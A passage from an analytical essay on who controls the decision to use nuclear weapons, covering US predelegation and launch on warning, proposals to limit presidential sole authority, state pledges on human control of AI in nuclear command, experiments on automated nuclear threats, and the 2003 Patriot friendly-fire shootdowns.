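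The main difficulty for this view is that Eisenhower spent two years narrowing a document he expected only six or seven commanders to read. If presidential control had existed only for show, he would have had no reason to tighten it in secret. McNamara's complaint in 1963 and Clifford's corrections in 1968 were private too. All three plainly thought the limits on commanders mattered, whatever they told the public.

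### The case that presidents enforced it

On 10 August 1945, the day after the bombing of Nagasaki, General Groves reported that a third bomb would be ready to drop after 17 or 18 August. General George Marshall, the Army's chief of staff, replied that it was "not to be released over Japan without express authority from the President". Commerce Secretary Henry Wallace recorded in his diary that Truman had found the thought of killing another 100,000 people too horrible. In 1948 Truman told Defense Secretary James Forrestal that he did not want "some dashing lieutenant colonel" deciding when to drop an atomic bomb.

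Perry and Collina, whom Knight-Boyle quotes, conclude that the original reason for presidential control of nuclear weapons had "everything to do with never using them again" and nothing to do with speed. Wellerstein's *The Most Awful Responsibility* (December 2025) goes further, presenting Truman as possibly the most anti-nuclear American president of the twentieth century, according to Wellerstein's own summary in *Books by Alex Wellerstein*.

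Other presidents also held back. The political scientist Nina Tannenwald argues in *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007) that a strong norm against nuclear use developed after 1945, and that by the 1960s the United States effectively had a no-first-use policy. In the Taiwan crisis of 1958, Eisenhower ordered that the first response to any Chinese attack be conventional, while his officials were still drafting advance authority for his commanders to use nuclear weapons.

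The most revealing case is from early 1968, when North Vietnamese troops were massing around the American base at Khe Sanh. *How Close Did the United States Actually Get to Using Nuclear Weapons* (Milonopoulos 2018) reconstructs it from papers in Johnson's library. On 1 February General Wheeler asked his commanders whether there were suitable nuclear targets nearby. Admiral Ulysses Sharp, head of Pacific Command, replied that a group on Okinawa was already well into planning, under the code name Fracture Jaw. The next day Rostow warned Johnson that the generals might ask him to release tactical nuclear weapons, and Johnson telephoned Wheeler that evening. On 3 February Rostow took the blame for letting an aide raise the subject with Wheeler.

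The planning went on anyway, and on 10 February General William Westmoreland, who commanded US forces in Vietnam, approved his part of it. By then Senator Eugene McCarthy, who was running against Johnson, had said in an interview that he knew of demands to use nuclear weapons. Johnson discovered that the work had continued, and an aide remembered him as "extraordinarily upset". Sharp ended the project on 12 February and ordered his staff never to reveal that it had existed.

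Milonopoulos considers this a success for the taboo and an alarming failure of command, since the president learned how far the military had gone only after the press took an interest. But nobody in his account acted as if commanders could use the weapons without permission. Rostow expected the generals to request their release, and assured Johnson that there were no nuclear weapons in South Vietnam and that only a president could send them. Feaver's *Guarding the guardians* is largely about decisions like this one, on where to deploy weapons and how ready to keep them. A president who keeps the weapons out of a country doesn't have to rely on a general there to interpret his instructions correctly.

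The case is weaker evidence of what would happen in a real emergency, because Washington was reachable throughout and the instructions, written for "Sino-Soviet" forces, may not have covered an attack by North Vietnamese troops. Johnson also didn't need a taboo to refuse, since a CIA memorandum in 1966 and a Pentagon-funded study in 1967 had both found that the political damage would far outweigh the small military benefit. His successor, Nixon, urged Kissinger to "think big" about nuclear targets in Vietnam. Nixon never ordered such a strike, but the rule of presidential control would not have prevented one.

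### Starting a nuclear war and answering an attack

A third interpretation, which explains more of the evidence, is that presidents guarded the decision to start a nuclear war more closely than the decision to answer an attack. They gave air-defense commanders the most freedom to act on their own, because the enemy's bombers would already be overhead, and they let other commanders retaliate when there might be no president left to ask.

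Presidents were much less willing to share the power to strike first. In November 1950 Truman told reporters that the use of the bomb in Korea was under "active consideration". Clement Attlee, the British prime minister, came to Washington to ask for a written promise of consultation, but Truman would say only that he wished to keep Attlee informed. Knight-Boyle quotes a 1951 State Department paper, according to which commitments to others should "in no way" limit the president's authority.

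Eisenhower also made consultation with Britain depend on the circumstances at the time, in an agreement of June 1958. Three weeks later he met his officials to settle how an American general in Europe might use nuclear weapons without consulting him. The two decisions were consistent because he could withdraw a general's permission whenever he liked, whereas an ally with a right to be consulted might have used it to stop him.

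The clause that let commanders answer a conventional attack with nuclear weapons is the hardest to reconcile with this interpretation, because an American commander would have started the nuclear war. Eisenhower attached tighter conditions to this authority than to air defense, but from 1959 to 1968 the rule on starting a nuclear war still had a written exception. It covered Central Europe, where such a war was most likely to begin.

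Johnson's 1968 changes removed the exception, if Clifford described them correctly. The interpretation fits the American evidence after that date, but there are so few documents that little could contradict it.

Launch on warning makes it harder for a president to tell whether he is starting a war or answering an attack. If he launches on a false alarm, he starts a nuclear war while believing he is retaliating.

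### Major Hering's question

Giving one person control of a decision does not ensure that the decision is sound. In late 1973 Harold Hering, an Air Force major who had flown rescue helicopters in Vietnam, was training in California to join a Minuteman crew. He asked how he could know that an order to launch his missiles came from a sane president. He assumed there were checks on the president's decision and wanted to know what they were.

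The Air Force took Hering out of training and moved to discharge him for "failure to demonstrate acceptable qualities of leadership". It told a board of inquiry that a launch officer did not need to know whether an order was lawful. Hering replied that he did need to know, "because I am a human being". The board ruled against him. He left the Air Force in 1975 and became a truck driver. General Russell Dougherty later claimed that Hering had put his own conditions on turning the key. Hering denied this and said he had always been willing to follow orders, but would have done so with a troubled conscience.

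In a similar case in January 1981, according to the U.S. Claims Court (1989), a training commander recommended permanently barring another trainee from nuclear duty. The commander assumed that the man would insist on knowing the circumstances of a launch "before he could turn keys".

The Air Force took this position because if every crew could demand an explanation, nobody could count on the missiles, and an enemy might doubt that they would be launched. But the legal duty to refuse unlawful orders is of little use to crews who cannot find out whether an order is lawful. Feaver told the Senate that officers presume an order is legal if it comes through the chain of command. The legal check therefore depends on the few senior officers who hear from the president directly.

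Senior officials have twice tried to strengthen that check informally. In 1974 Schlesinger, worried by Nixon's behavior, told military officials to come to him or Kissinger if the president gave a nuclear order. In January 2021 Milley told officers to call him if President Donald Trump gave one. Knight-Boyle points out that their subordinates had no obligation to comply. Both men were loosening presidential control, as predelegation did, but to make a launch harder rather than easier. The scholars Richard Betts and Matthew Waxman object that a safeguard that depends on military disobedience without clear legal backing is unreliable and sets a bad constitutional precedent.

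### Proposals to limit sole authority

Truman took control of the bomb to guard against generals, but reformers now want to limit the president's own power to use it. Their campaign gained urgency in 2026, during the war with Iran. On 7 April Trump wrote online, "A whole civilization will die tonight." In June *No single person should have the power to launch nuclear weapons* (2026), an opinion article in the Los Angeles Times, called for presidents to consult senior cabinet members and congressional leaders before using nuclear weapons first. Slovic and McDermott's *Why Congress and senior officials must deny Trump a 'nuclear escape'* (2026) argued that Trump had many of the psychological traits that can lead to unwise nuclear use. Kyrylenko's *Coalition Urges Congress to Stop Trump From Nuking Iran* (2026) reported that in November more than 200 organizations asked Congress to prevent a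 nuclear attack on Iran.

The best-known proposal is the *Restricting First Use of Nuclear Weapons Act of 2025*, which Senator Edward Markey introduced in the U.S. Senate with six colleagues. It would forbid spending federal money on a first-use strike unless Congress had declared war and expressly authorized the strike. The bill defines first use as a strike launched before the defense secretary and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs have confirmed to the president "that there has been a nuclear strike" on the United States or its allies.

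This definition would have outlawed Eisenhower's clause on conventional attack. Its effect on launch on warning is less clear, because incoming missiles may not count as a strike before they explode. If they do not, the bill would ban launch on warning without mentioning it. If they do, two officials misled by a false alarm could satisfy the law by confirming an attack that was not happening. The bill also makes no exception if an attack on Washington kills one of the two officials, so a surviving president might have to appoint a replacement before he could lawfully retaliate. Congress Docket (2025), a website that tracks legislation, showed no action on the bill by June 2026 beyond its referral to committee.

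Other proposals would add a second person to the decision. A 2025 bill by Representative Scott Peters would require the defense secretary to certify to Congress that a first-strike order is valid and legal. Betts and Waxman would have the defense secretary certify that the order is valid and the attorney general that it is legal, except during an enemy attack. Knight-Boyle objects that officials would first have to agree on whether an attack was under way, and that unelected appointees would gain a veto over an elected president. The official might also be dead or out of reach, though this matters less under the Betts and Waxman plan because it exempts enemy attacks, when this is most likely.

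A second signature would probably help most with the danger that worries Greg Weaver, the former nuclear planner. He doubts that a president could start a nuclear war on an ordinary day, but sees little protection against a president who behaves erratically during a war, when the legal limits are looser. In his example, a strike that killed 7 million Russian civilians could be lawful if the military could show that it would save 170 million Americans. A wartime president would usually have hours or days to choose such a strike, enough time for another official to question it.

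A signature would not help a president facing an incoming attack. Reagan wrote in his memoirs of having "six minutes to decide how to respond to a blip on a radar scope". Perry and Collina want to take the silo missiles off alert and end launch on warning to give the president more time. Weaver replies that the Minuteman's guidance system was built to run continuously, and that some missiles fail when crews switch it back on after maintenance. This problem, like the fear that countries would race to put their missiles back on alert, is a reason to keep the missiles ready but does not justify launching them on warning.

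After reviewing these proposals, Knight-Boyle suspects that sole authority may be the best arrangement available, and that only abolishing nuclear weapons would remove its risks. She also doesn't expect any president to limit his own power. Presidents did limit their own control in one respect, by letting generals act without them, but they never gave anyone the power to refuse them.

### The arrangements side by side

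The next table shows who decides under each of the main arrangements, when, on what evidence and with how much time. It leaves out Pakistan, where no order delegating authority is public.

| Arrangement | Who decides | When | On what evidence | In how much time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US first use on the president's initiative | The president | Whenever he chooses | None required | No limit |
| US air defense, 1956 to about 1992 | Air-defense commanders | President in advance, commander during the raid | Radar and identification of hostile aircraft | Minutes |
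| Major attack on US forces abroad, 1959 to 1968 | The regional commander, if he could not consult in time | President in advance, commander during the battle | The assault on his own troops, nuclear or not | As long as his forces could hold |
| US retaliation without a president, from 1959, end date uncertain | The head of the Strategic Air Command, and regional commanders | President in advance, commander after the attack | Confirmed nuclear attack and no contact with Washington | No fixed limit |
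| US launch on warning, since 1979 | The president | During the attack | Satellites and radars | Probably under ten minutes |
| Soviet forces in Cuba, draft order of 1962 | Local commanders | In advance, but unsigned | An invasion and no contact with Moscow | Perhaps hours |
| Perimeter | The leader, then a duty crew | Leader in a crisis, crew after the explosions | Instruments that detect explosions and lost communications | No public figure |
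| British sealed letters | The prime minister, and sometimes the captain | On taking office | A captain's checks that the state no longer functions | Days |
| North Korea, since 2022 | Probably officials whom Kim appoints | Plan fixed in advance | An attack that endangers the command system | "Immediately" |
| Russian launch on warning | The president | During the attack | Reliable data on a launch | Minutes for ballistic missiles |
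| Chinese early-warning counterstrike, as reported | The top leadership | During the attack | Satellites, and radar if they wait for it | Minutes |

The arrangement in the first row has the strictest rules about who decides and the loosest about evidence, which is close to what Hering noticed. The procedures can establish that the order comes from the president, but they do not require him to have a good reason for it. The British letters can give a captain both full control and days to decide. How tightly a leader holds the decision is largely separate from how well anyone can make it, so reforms that improve one may not improve the other.

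### Whether control eroded

Most exceptions to presidential control came early and were later cut back, so "erosion" doesn't quite fit. Eisenhower made the first exception in 1956, eight years after the National Security Council adopted the rule, and most of the others followed within three years. Johnson narrowed them in 1968. The air-defense authority apparently ended in 1992, and Blair dates a broader rollback to about 1993. General Kehler told Knight-Boyle that officials gradually recognized that "the risks outweighed the benefits".

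She adds that better warning and communications made the tightening possible, since a president could now respond quickly himself. That suggests the United States partly replaced one way of loosening control, predelegation, with another, launch on warning. A president who can launch before the first warhead lands has less need for a general who can launch after the president's death. The dates fit, since launch on warning entered the war plan in 1979 and the known rollbacks of predelegation came in the 1990s, but no released document connects the two.

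Predelegation also weakened presidential control without removing human control. A commander who used Eisenhower's instructions would have been a person weighing evidence, often more evidence than a president has during an attack. Recent pledges about AI require a human to make the decision, and Eisenhower's instructions arguably met that requirement.

"Erosion" describes launch on warning better than it describes predelegation. Presidents kept the decision to launch, but recallable bombers had given them hours to make it, and launch on warning left them only a few minutes.

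## What states promise about AI and nuclear weapons, 2018 to 2026

In August 2019 two American deterrence specialists, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, proposed using AI to address how little time a president would have to respond to a nuclear attack. The president would decide beforehand how to answer each kind of attack, and the AI would detect the attack, choose the matching response and send the order. Several governments have since promised that humans will keep the decision to use nuclear weapons, and the proposal is a useful test of how much those promises cover.

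### An American Dead Hand

Lowther and McGiffin (2019), in *America Needs a "Dead Hand"*, began by arguing that new Russian and Chinese weapons would leave even less time to respond than ballistic missiles do. They quoted an engineer who thought a hypersonic cruise missile might strike six minutes after launch. Stealthy cruise missiles can fly low and take winding routes that are hard to track by radar, and an enemy might fire them first to cripple the command system before the president chose a response.

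They considered three other remedies. The United States could prepare to ride out a first strike, for example by moving its land-based missiles onto roads and railways, but many Americans would die, possibly including the country's leaders. It could strike first on intelligence that an enemy was about to attack, which they called contrary to American values but perhaps better than destruction. Or it could place missiles near its adversaries' borders, so that they too had only minutes to respond, and hope they would then negotiate. That would fail if even one power, such as China, refused to take part.

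Their fourth option, the AI, was more ambitious than the Soviet Dead Hand, or Perimeter, which would act only after nuclear explosions. The proposed American system would assess the incoming attack itself and choose from responses the president had already approved. It would combine the advance decision of predelegation with the evidence used in launch on warning, and replace the commander with software. Unlike Eisenhower's orders, it would not require anyone to confirm the attack or try to reach the president first.

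Lowther and McGiffin were less certain than their title suggests. They wrote that AI was "no panacea" and that a program could not learn nuclear war by repetition, the way AlphaGo Zero had learned the board game Go. Whatever the United States built, their main concern was that current plans ignored the loss of time. Field (2019), in *Strangelove redux*, a report for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, summed up the idea as giving AI control over the launch button. That is accurate about the last step but leaves out the president's earlier approval of the options, which a defender would stress.

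O'Brien (2019) gave the fullest reply a month later in *Whither Skynet?*. He thought the threat was mostly old. Russia's Avangard glide vehicle is harder to track than an ordinary intercontinental missile but slower over a long flight, so it gives a president more warning. The Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, could not reach the headquarters in Nebraska and would struggle to get near Washington. For decades, submarines had been able to fire cruise missiles at the capital. He thought Russia built the new weapons to get past American missile defenses, as Putin had said openly.

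The Pentagon found in 1981 that a submarine attack could arrive too quickly for launch on warning, which supports O'Brien's point that the problem is old and shows that it was real. But software can shorten only the time it takes to decide and send an order. If radar misses a stealthy cruise missile, an AI has nothing to react to either. If the sensors report an attack, the AI would launch before anything had exploded, without officers comparing screens as they did in 1979.

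O'Brien also doubted that software could cope with unreliable data. A Go program is given the exact position of every piece, but an enemy would feed false information to sensors before a war and destroy them once it began. He did want AI to sort intelligence for analysts. In 1962 the CIA had photographs of the Soviet ship *Aleksandrovsk* loading at a warhead storage site in northern Russia and unloading in Cuba, but nobody connected them until January 1963, after the crisis. He concluded that AI should be "a decision-aid, not the decision-maker", which is close to the position in the official pledges.

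### The wording of the promises

| Promise | Date | Main wording | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| British policy on military AI | June 2022 | "human political control" of nuclear weapons at all times | Government policy |
| Joint paper by the United States, Britain and France | July 2022 | "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" | Political statement |
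| US Nuclear Posture Review | October 2022 | A human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and executing the president's decisions | Policy, which a president can change |
| United States and China | 16 November 2024 | "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | Statement by two leaders |
| US defense authorization act for 2025 | December 2024 | AI should not compromise the principle of "positive human actions" in executing the president's decisions | Statute, but a declaration of policy |
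| UN General Assembly resolution 80/23 | 1 December 2025 | "human control and oversight is maintained" over nuclear command systems | Not binding |
| India's statement at the UN | 19 October 2026 | The decision to use nuclear weapons "should be taken by humans" | Political statement |

Only the authorization act is law, and in it Congress states a policy about what AI "should not" do, with no penalty. Congress would still have to pass another act to remove that policy, whereas a president can replace a posture review. The American, British and French governments wrote their joint paper for the 2022 review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which recognizes them as nuclear-weapon states.

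President Joe Biden and President Xi Jinping made the 2024 statement at a meeting in Lima. It is the only text in the table that the United States and a nuclear rival both affirmed in the same words. Paul Scharre and Michael Depp, who had argued for such a step earlier in 2024, called it "a valuable first step" in an interview with War on the Rocks (2026).

Two later meetings did not add to the list. The 2026 review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty ended in May without consensus, according to Jiji Press' *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution* (2026), so it produced no agreed final text that could have included a pledge on AI. In September, the United States and China agreed to a dialogue on AI after a summit between Trump and Xi, Axios reported that month in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. Washington also announced a channel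 for AI incidents. Such a channel might help in a nuclear scare that began with a software fault, but it does not settle who decides on nuclear use.

### The vote of December 2025

Mexico proposed the UN resolution, according to Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6*. The Assembly's disarmament committee approved it on 6 November 2025 by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions (Klare, 2025, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*). The full Assembly adopted it on 1 December by 118 to 9, again with 44 abstentions. Argentina, Burundi, the Central African Republic, North Korea, France, Israel, Russia, Britain and the United States voted against it, according to the United Nations record. China, India and Pakistan abstained, so no nuclear-armed state voted in favor.

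The vote on the UN General Assembly resolution *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) is odd because the resolution's preamble takes note of the American and Chinese statement of 2024 and quotes the French and British policy. According to Mennesson and Harjani's *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (2026), France, Britain and the United States objected that the text did not reflect the benefits AI might bring to nuclear command. They are right that it omits these, since the only benefits it mentions are for verifying disarmament. Russia thought it premature for the Assembly to take up the subject before the nuclear states had discussed it among themselves. China's reasons were similar to those of the other nuclear powers. Pakistan objected that the resolution covered only command systems and ignored differences in how nuclear states manage those systems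 and disclose information about them.

The resolution's wording suggests another reason for opposing it, which none of the three Western governments gave. They had promised human involvement in "critical" actions and reserved the right to decide which actions are critical. The resolution "demands" human control and oversight over the command systems as a whole, and urges governments to publish policies that put this into practice. Mennesson and Harjani think the nuclear states opposed the resolution because even a non-binding text can create expectations about how they should behave.

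The United States also voted against a separate resolution on military AI in general, which the committee approved by 166 to 5. The US had supported a similar resolution in 2024. Klare quotes the US delegation's warning about "a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control over a critical technology". The warning concerned this general resolution, but it suggests that Washington's objections went beyond the treatment of AI's benefits.

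Without waiting for an agreed text, India's delegate, Manish Tewari, told the committee in October 2026 that AI in nuclear command "raises real questions" and that humans should decide whether to use nuclear weapons, according to News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026). Israel, North Korea, Pakistan and Russia are absent from the table. Russia's nuclear doctrine leaves the decision to use nuclear weapons to its president, which is close to a pledge in substance but is not a promise about AI.

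### What the words rule out

The next table applies the main texts to four arrangements. "Open" means that the wording doesn't prevent the arrangement.

| Text | A commander acts on advance authority | The president launches on warning | AI filters warnings or drafts options, and the president decides | AI launches under options the president approved in advance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British policy, 2022 | Doubtful | Open | Open | Forbidden |
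| US, British and French paper, 2022 | Open | Open | Open if humans take part in every "critical" action | Forbidden |
| US and China, 2024 | Open | Open | Open | Probably forbidden, but arguable |
| US authorization act | Open | Open | Open | Contrary to policy |
| UN resolution, 2025 | Open | Open | Open under human oversight | Forbidden |
| India, 2026 | Open | Open | Open | Probably forbidden, but arguable |

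Predelegation is consistent with almost all of these promises because the commander is human. The exception is Britain's promise of "human political control", because military officers are not politicians. That promise would be hard to reconcile with giving an officer the authority that the head of Bomber Command held in 1962, or with a sealed letter telling a submarine captain to use his own judgment. A prime minister might answer that writing the letter was itself an act of political control.

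Lowther and McGiffin's system raises the same question. They wrote that the president "will decide ahead of time", so a defender could claim that a human had made the decision, which is all that the American and Chinese statement requires. Bundy doubted a similar defense of Johnson's claim to sole control in 1964. The argument is weaker still for a machine, because a president cannot foresee every false alarm, and a program would apply his instructions without the doubts a person might have about whether the facts fit them. The 2022 joint paper rules out this defense because it also requires human involvement in "executing" decisions.

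None of the texts rules out launch on warning, sets a minimum time for the decision, or specifies what evidence a president needs.

The cases most likely to arise are in the fourth column. Suppose that at 3:02 in the morning a program combines satellite and radar data and reports a 96 percent chance that 200 missiles are approaching. The officers on duty see the figure but not the readings behind it. A second program ranks three retaliatory strikes and recommends the middle one. At 3:10 the president hears the figure, looks at the list and approves the recommendation. A human controlled the decision, as the American and Chinese statement requires, and humans carried it out, as Congress wanted. The 2022 paper also requires human "involvement" in informing the president, and whether the officers' part met that requirement depends on whether they could have contradicted the program.

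A program that shows its readings, flags a faulty radar and reports that the satellites have detected nothing would help the president see a false alarm, while one that reduces everything to a single figure might hide the error. The two deserve different judgments, but none of the pledges distinguishes between them.

A machine that only informs leaders can still do harm. The Soviet Union had a computer program called VRYAN that estimated the risk of an American first strike, while human leaders made every decision. According to *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025), its operators fed it selected data that tended to confirm their suspicions, and this bias contributed to the Soviet war scare of 1983.

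The definition of AI leaves another gap. Mennesson and Harjani apply the term to systems trained on large datasets, not to those that follow rules a programmer wrote. By that definition, a launch system with fixed rules, such as a seismic threshold and a dead telephone line, contains no AI. The UN resolution's demand for human control covers such a system because it applies to all nuclear command systems, "including" those with AI, but its request that governments rule out systems that "autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use covers only systems with AI.

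### How far AI has entered nuclear command

The official evidence concerns missile warning rather than launch. American early-warning radars already detect and track missiles with partly automated equipment, and human operators interpret the results. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi 2026), written for the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, describes two newer projects. In 2024 the contractor Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software for the Space Force to reduce false missile tracks, using an object's speed, shape and altitude to judge whether it is a missile. In September 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that adapts commercial technology, was planning software to combine satellite, radar and other intelligence and find connections that analysts might miss. A development contract and a plan do not establish that the software is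 in service.

Assessments from outside the government are consistent with this. Scharre and Depp told War on the Rocks that AI in nuclear operations was "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon, which was more interested in using AI for planning, intelligence analysis and office work. They said it was making some progress with AI to protect nuclear command networks from hackers. Scharre and Depp are informed, but they were judging a secret subject from outside. Most other writing on AI in nuclear command describes what it could do, as do most of Agahi's suggestions, such as comparing the heat of a suspected launch with records of earlier ones.

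The Pentagon used AI in the 2026 war with Iran, mainly to support intelligence analysis and planning. The war was conventional, but intelligence reports also shape what a president believes about an enemy's intentions before any missile alarm. An AI could therefore influence a nuclear decision without being part of the nuclear command system, and pledges about that system might not cover it.

A filter that recognized objects by speed and altitude might have identified the falling rocket body that alarmed the Pentagon in October 1979. It probably would have done little in November 1979 or June 1980, because neither fault was in the sensors. If one program merged the satellite and radar data for every command post, a fault in it could corrupt both kinds of evidence, and officers would lose the independent readings that exposed those two errors.

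Engineers would also have to train and test the program on simulations, because nobody has records of a nuclear missile attack. Good results in simulations might not carry over to a real crisis. An enemy who tampered with the training data could teach it to ignore a particular threat. Mennesson and Harjani also worry that operators under pressure will trust a recommendation too readily because it looks more objective than a colleague's opinion.

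### Would automated threats work?

Lowther and McGiffin wanted automation to deter an attack. Joshua Schwartz of Carnegie Mellon University and Michael Horowitz of the University of Pennsylvania asked whether an aggressor might use it to win a confrontation. They drew on the economist Thomas Schelling, who compared a nuclear crisis to two drivers racing toward each other. A driver who visibly throws his steering wheel out of the window wins, because the other must swerve or die. A threat of nuclear war against a nuclear power is hard to believe, because carrying it out would be suicidal. Self-preservation wouldn't stop a machine, so switching one on might work like throwing away the wheel.

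In their survey experiments, Russia invades Estonia in 2030. Every participant first read that Putin had vaguely warned NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against his forces there. They then read a version with an explicit threat to fire at least one nuclear weapon at Britain and other European countries if NATO did so. In one variant Putin would order the strike himself, and in the other an AI system would launch automatically. In both, British and American intelligence had confirmed his preparations.

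| Study | Participants | Rise in perceived chance of nuclear use, automated against ordinary explicit threat | Effect on support for defying the threat | Rise in perceived risk of accidental use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, September 2023 | 800 members of the British public | 12.3 percentage points | 20 percent strongly opposed defiance, against 10.9 percent | More than 13 points |
| 2, February 2024 | About 1,060 members of the public | Significant | In the expected direction, but not significant | Significant |
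| 3, October 2024 | 117 members of Parliament | 0.6 points, not significant | Down by about 9 points | 1.6 points, not significant |

The second study used milder wording to make an effect harder to find, leaving out the line that a computer would make the final decision. The third used the same milder wording with politicians and showed each of them both explicit threats in random order.

Whether the threat was explicit mattered in every study. In the first, 35 percent of participants thought Russia would probably use a nuclear weapon after the vague threat, and 56 percent after an explicit one. Support for defying Putin fell from 54 to 45 percent. Automating the threat had less effect, especially among politicians, the participants closest to power. They did not think an automated strike much more likely than an ordinary one (39.1 against 38.5 percent). They were more inclined to back down,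 but only by 0.18 points on the seven-point scale.

Schwartz and Horowitz offer two explanations for this mismatch. The politicians may have been less sure of their estimates when the threat came from a machine, with which nobody can bargain, and so avoided the worst outcome. Or they may have thought a machine would give them a better excuse to give voters. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) later summarized the results more boldly, stating that automated threats were more credible and made respondents more willing to back down. It did not separate the public from the politicians, who did not find the threats significantly more credible.

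The scenario also removed a large practical difficulty by having intelligence agencies confirm that Putin had switched the system on. A real government would have to guess whether the machine existed, whether it was running and whether Putin had kept a way to stop it. He would want the public to believe that he couldn't stop it. An automated threat would therefore have to be public, unlike Eisenhower's secret authorizations, and a leader could bluff by claiming to have a machine he had never built. The experiment is better evidence that such a claim would frighten people than that the system would be worth building.

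It also found that explicit nuclear threats, automated or not, made the public more hostile to Russia, more willing to raise military spending and less willing to give up British nuclear weapons. In the first study, automation did not significantly strengthen these reactions, so a leader who had already decided to make an open nuclear threat would provoke little further backlash by automating it.

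### Turning the pledge into procedures

*AI and Nuclear Command* (Arms Control Today, November 2026) called for cooperative security agreements that would turn the broad principle of human control into operational safeguards. The UN resolution makes a similar but weaker request, asking governments to publish their policies, affirm that AI will not initiate decisions on nuclear use, and voluntarily tell other states how they implement this, within the limits of national security. Mennesson and Harjani note that it remains undecided how to define human control, what counts as oversight, and how to hold anyone accountable when the systems are secret.

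Eisenhower's secret instructions are a useful comparison. Whatever their faults, they were much more specific than any public pledge on AI about who could act, when and against what. The false alarms suggest what an equally specific pledge might contain:

- Officers would receive raw readings from at least two kinds of sensor by a route that the AI does not control.
- The AI would report its uncertainty and identify the sensors behind each warning.
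- Crews would train with the software switched off, and with software that is deliberately wrong.
- Governments would define which actions are "critical" and name the official responsible for each.

Other countries could not easily check any of this. They can count missile silos from space, but no nuclear state would let them inspect the code in a command post. Publishing procedures, as Hayes has urged, is more realistic.

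A country's pledge about its own systems also doesn't cover interference with another country's. Schwartz and Horowitz cite war games by Jacquelyn Schneider and colleagues in which many teams that could exploit a cyber weakness in an opponent's nuclear command system did so. In one scenario, between 11 and 21 percent of the teams with such an advantage launched a nuclear attack. Adding software to nuclear command systems could create more weaknesses to exploit, even if a human makes every decision.

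O'Brien makes some of the most practical suggestions, which involve neither AI nor new promises. He would equip the next Air Force One for refueling in flight, so that a president could stay in the air longer and have more time to decide. He would also spread command posts among more mobile and fixed sites, and he suggested giving American submarines sealed letters like Britain's.

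## The same pressures on AI weapons and AI agents, 2003 to 2026

Most military AI works outside nuclear command, steering drones, defending bases and proposing targets. The armed forces that use it often face the same two pressures that loosened control of nuclear weapons: the link to the person in charge may fail, or there may be no time to wait for a decision. If the nuclear record is any guide to AI, it should make it possible to predict how governments respond to these pressures, and to tell when the prediction fails.

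### A prediction that could fail

| Pressure or event | Nuclear precedent | What to expect with AI | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The link to the decider may fail | Eisenhower's instructions to commanders | People grant authority in advance, and software uses it when contact is lost | Weapons that abort without a link, or links that hold |
| Too little time to decide | Launch on warning | A person still decides, but on little more than the machine's report | People who keep checking the evidence, or accept losses |
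| A strict public rule | Eisenhower's secret authorizations, and the "interim" launch option of 1979 | Secret or narrow exceptions that widen later | A government that drops the rule openly and all at once |
| A scare | Repairs to the warning system in 1980 | Tighter procedures | No change, or an end to the arrangement itself |

The evidence for the last row is the weakest. After the false alarms of 1979 and 1980, the Pentagon repaired its computers but kept launch on warning in the war plan. Johnson cut back Furtherance, the advance instructions to his commanders, though no known accident prompted him to. The nuclear record therefore supports a modest prediction that a scare leads to quick repairs, while leaders reduce the authority itself much later, if at all.

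Most of the cases below happened before this prediction was written, so it is easy to fit the prediction to them. A fairer test will be the revision of the Pentagon's main rule on autonomous weapons, which Trump ordered in June 2026. If the nuclear pattern holds, the new text will keep the language about human judgment and widen the exceptions.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The Patriot is an American system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. Its crew can approve each launch or switch on an automatic mode, in which the computer fires at what it classifies as a threat. The automatic mode exists because a ballistic missile may leave the crew only seconds to respond.

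On 23 March 2003, in the first days of the Iraq war, a Patriot crew shot down a British Tornado returning to Kuwait, killing both men aboard. The computer had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The British Ministry of Defence's 2004 inquiry, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710*, found that the crew had about a minute to decide and that the Tornado's identification signal was not working. The battery's communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so the crew could not get a full picture of the airspace. Their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system. According to the inquiry, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its course changed if the crew had waited.

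A person approved that launch, but on a machine's report and within a minute, much as a president would under launch on warning.

Paul Scharre, who had worked on autonomous weapons policy at the Pentagon, describes what came next in *Army of None* (2018). After the first accident, crews kept their launchers on standby as a precaution. On 2 April a battery's computer reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. An officer gave an ambiguous order to bring the launchers to ready, meaning only that the crew should prepare, but with the launchers off standby, the system, which was in automatic mode, fired. The missiles destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

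The Defense Science Board reviewed the shootdowns in its *Patriot System Performance* report (2005). Coalition aircraft had flown about 41,000 sorties, while the Patriots had engaged only nine ballistic missiles. The radars therefore had millions of chances to mistake a friendly aircraft for an enemy, so even a very rare error was likely to happen eventually. The board recommended giving operators more control, but the Army kept the automatic mode. John Hawley, an Army psychologist who studied the accidents, argued in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that the Army had been slow to train crews who could question the machine. The military had responded similarly in 1980, repairing its procedures without changing the capability.

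### Exceptions in the American rule

In November 2012 Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, according to a primer by the Congressional Research Service (2026). It defines an autonomous weapon as one that can choose and attack targets on its own once someone switches it on. The Federation of American Scientists noted that the directive aimed to prevent unintended attacks, which could result from software errors, enemy hacking or degraded communications.

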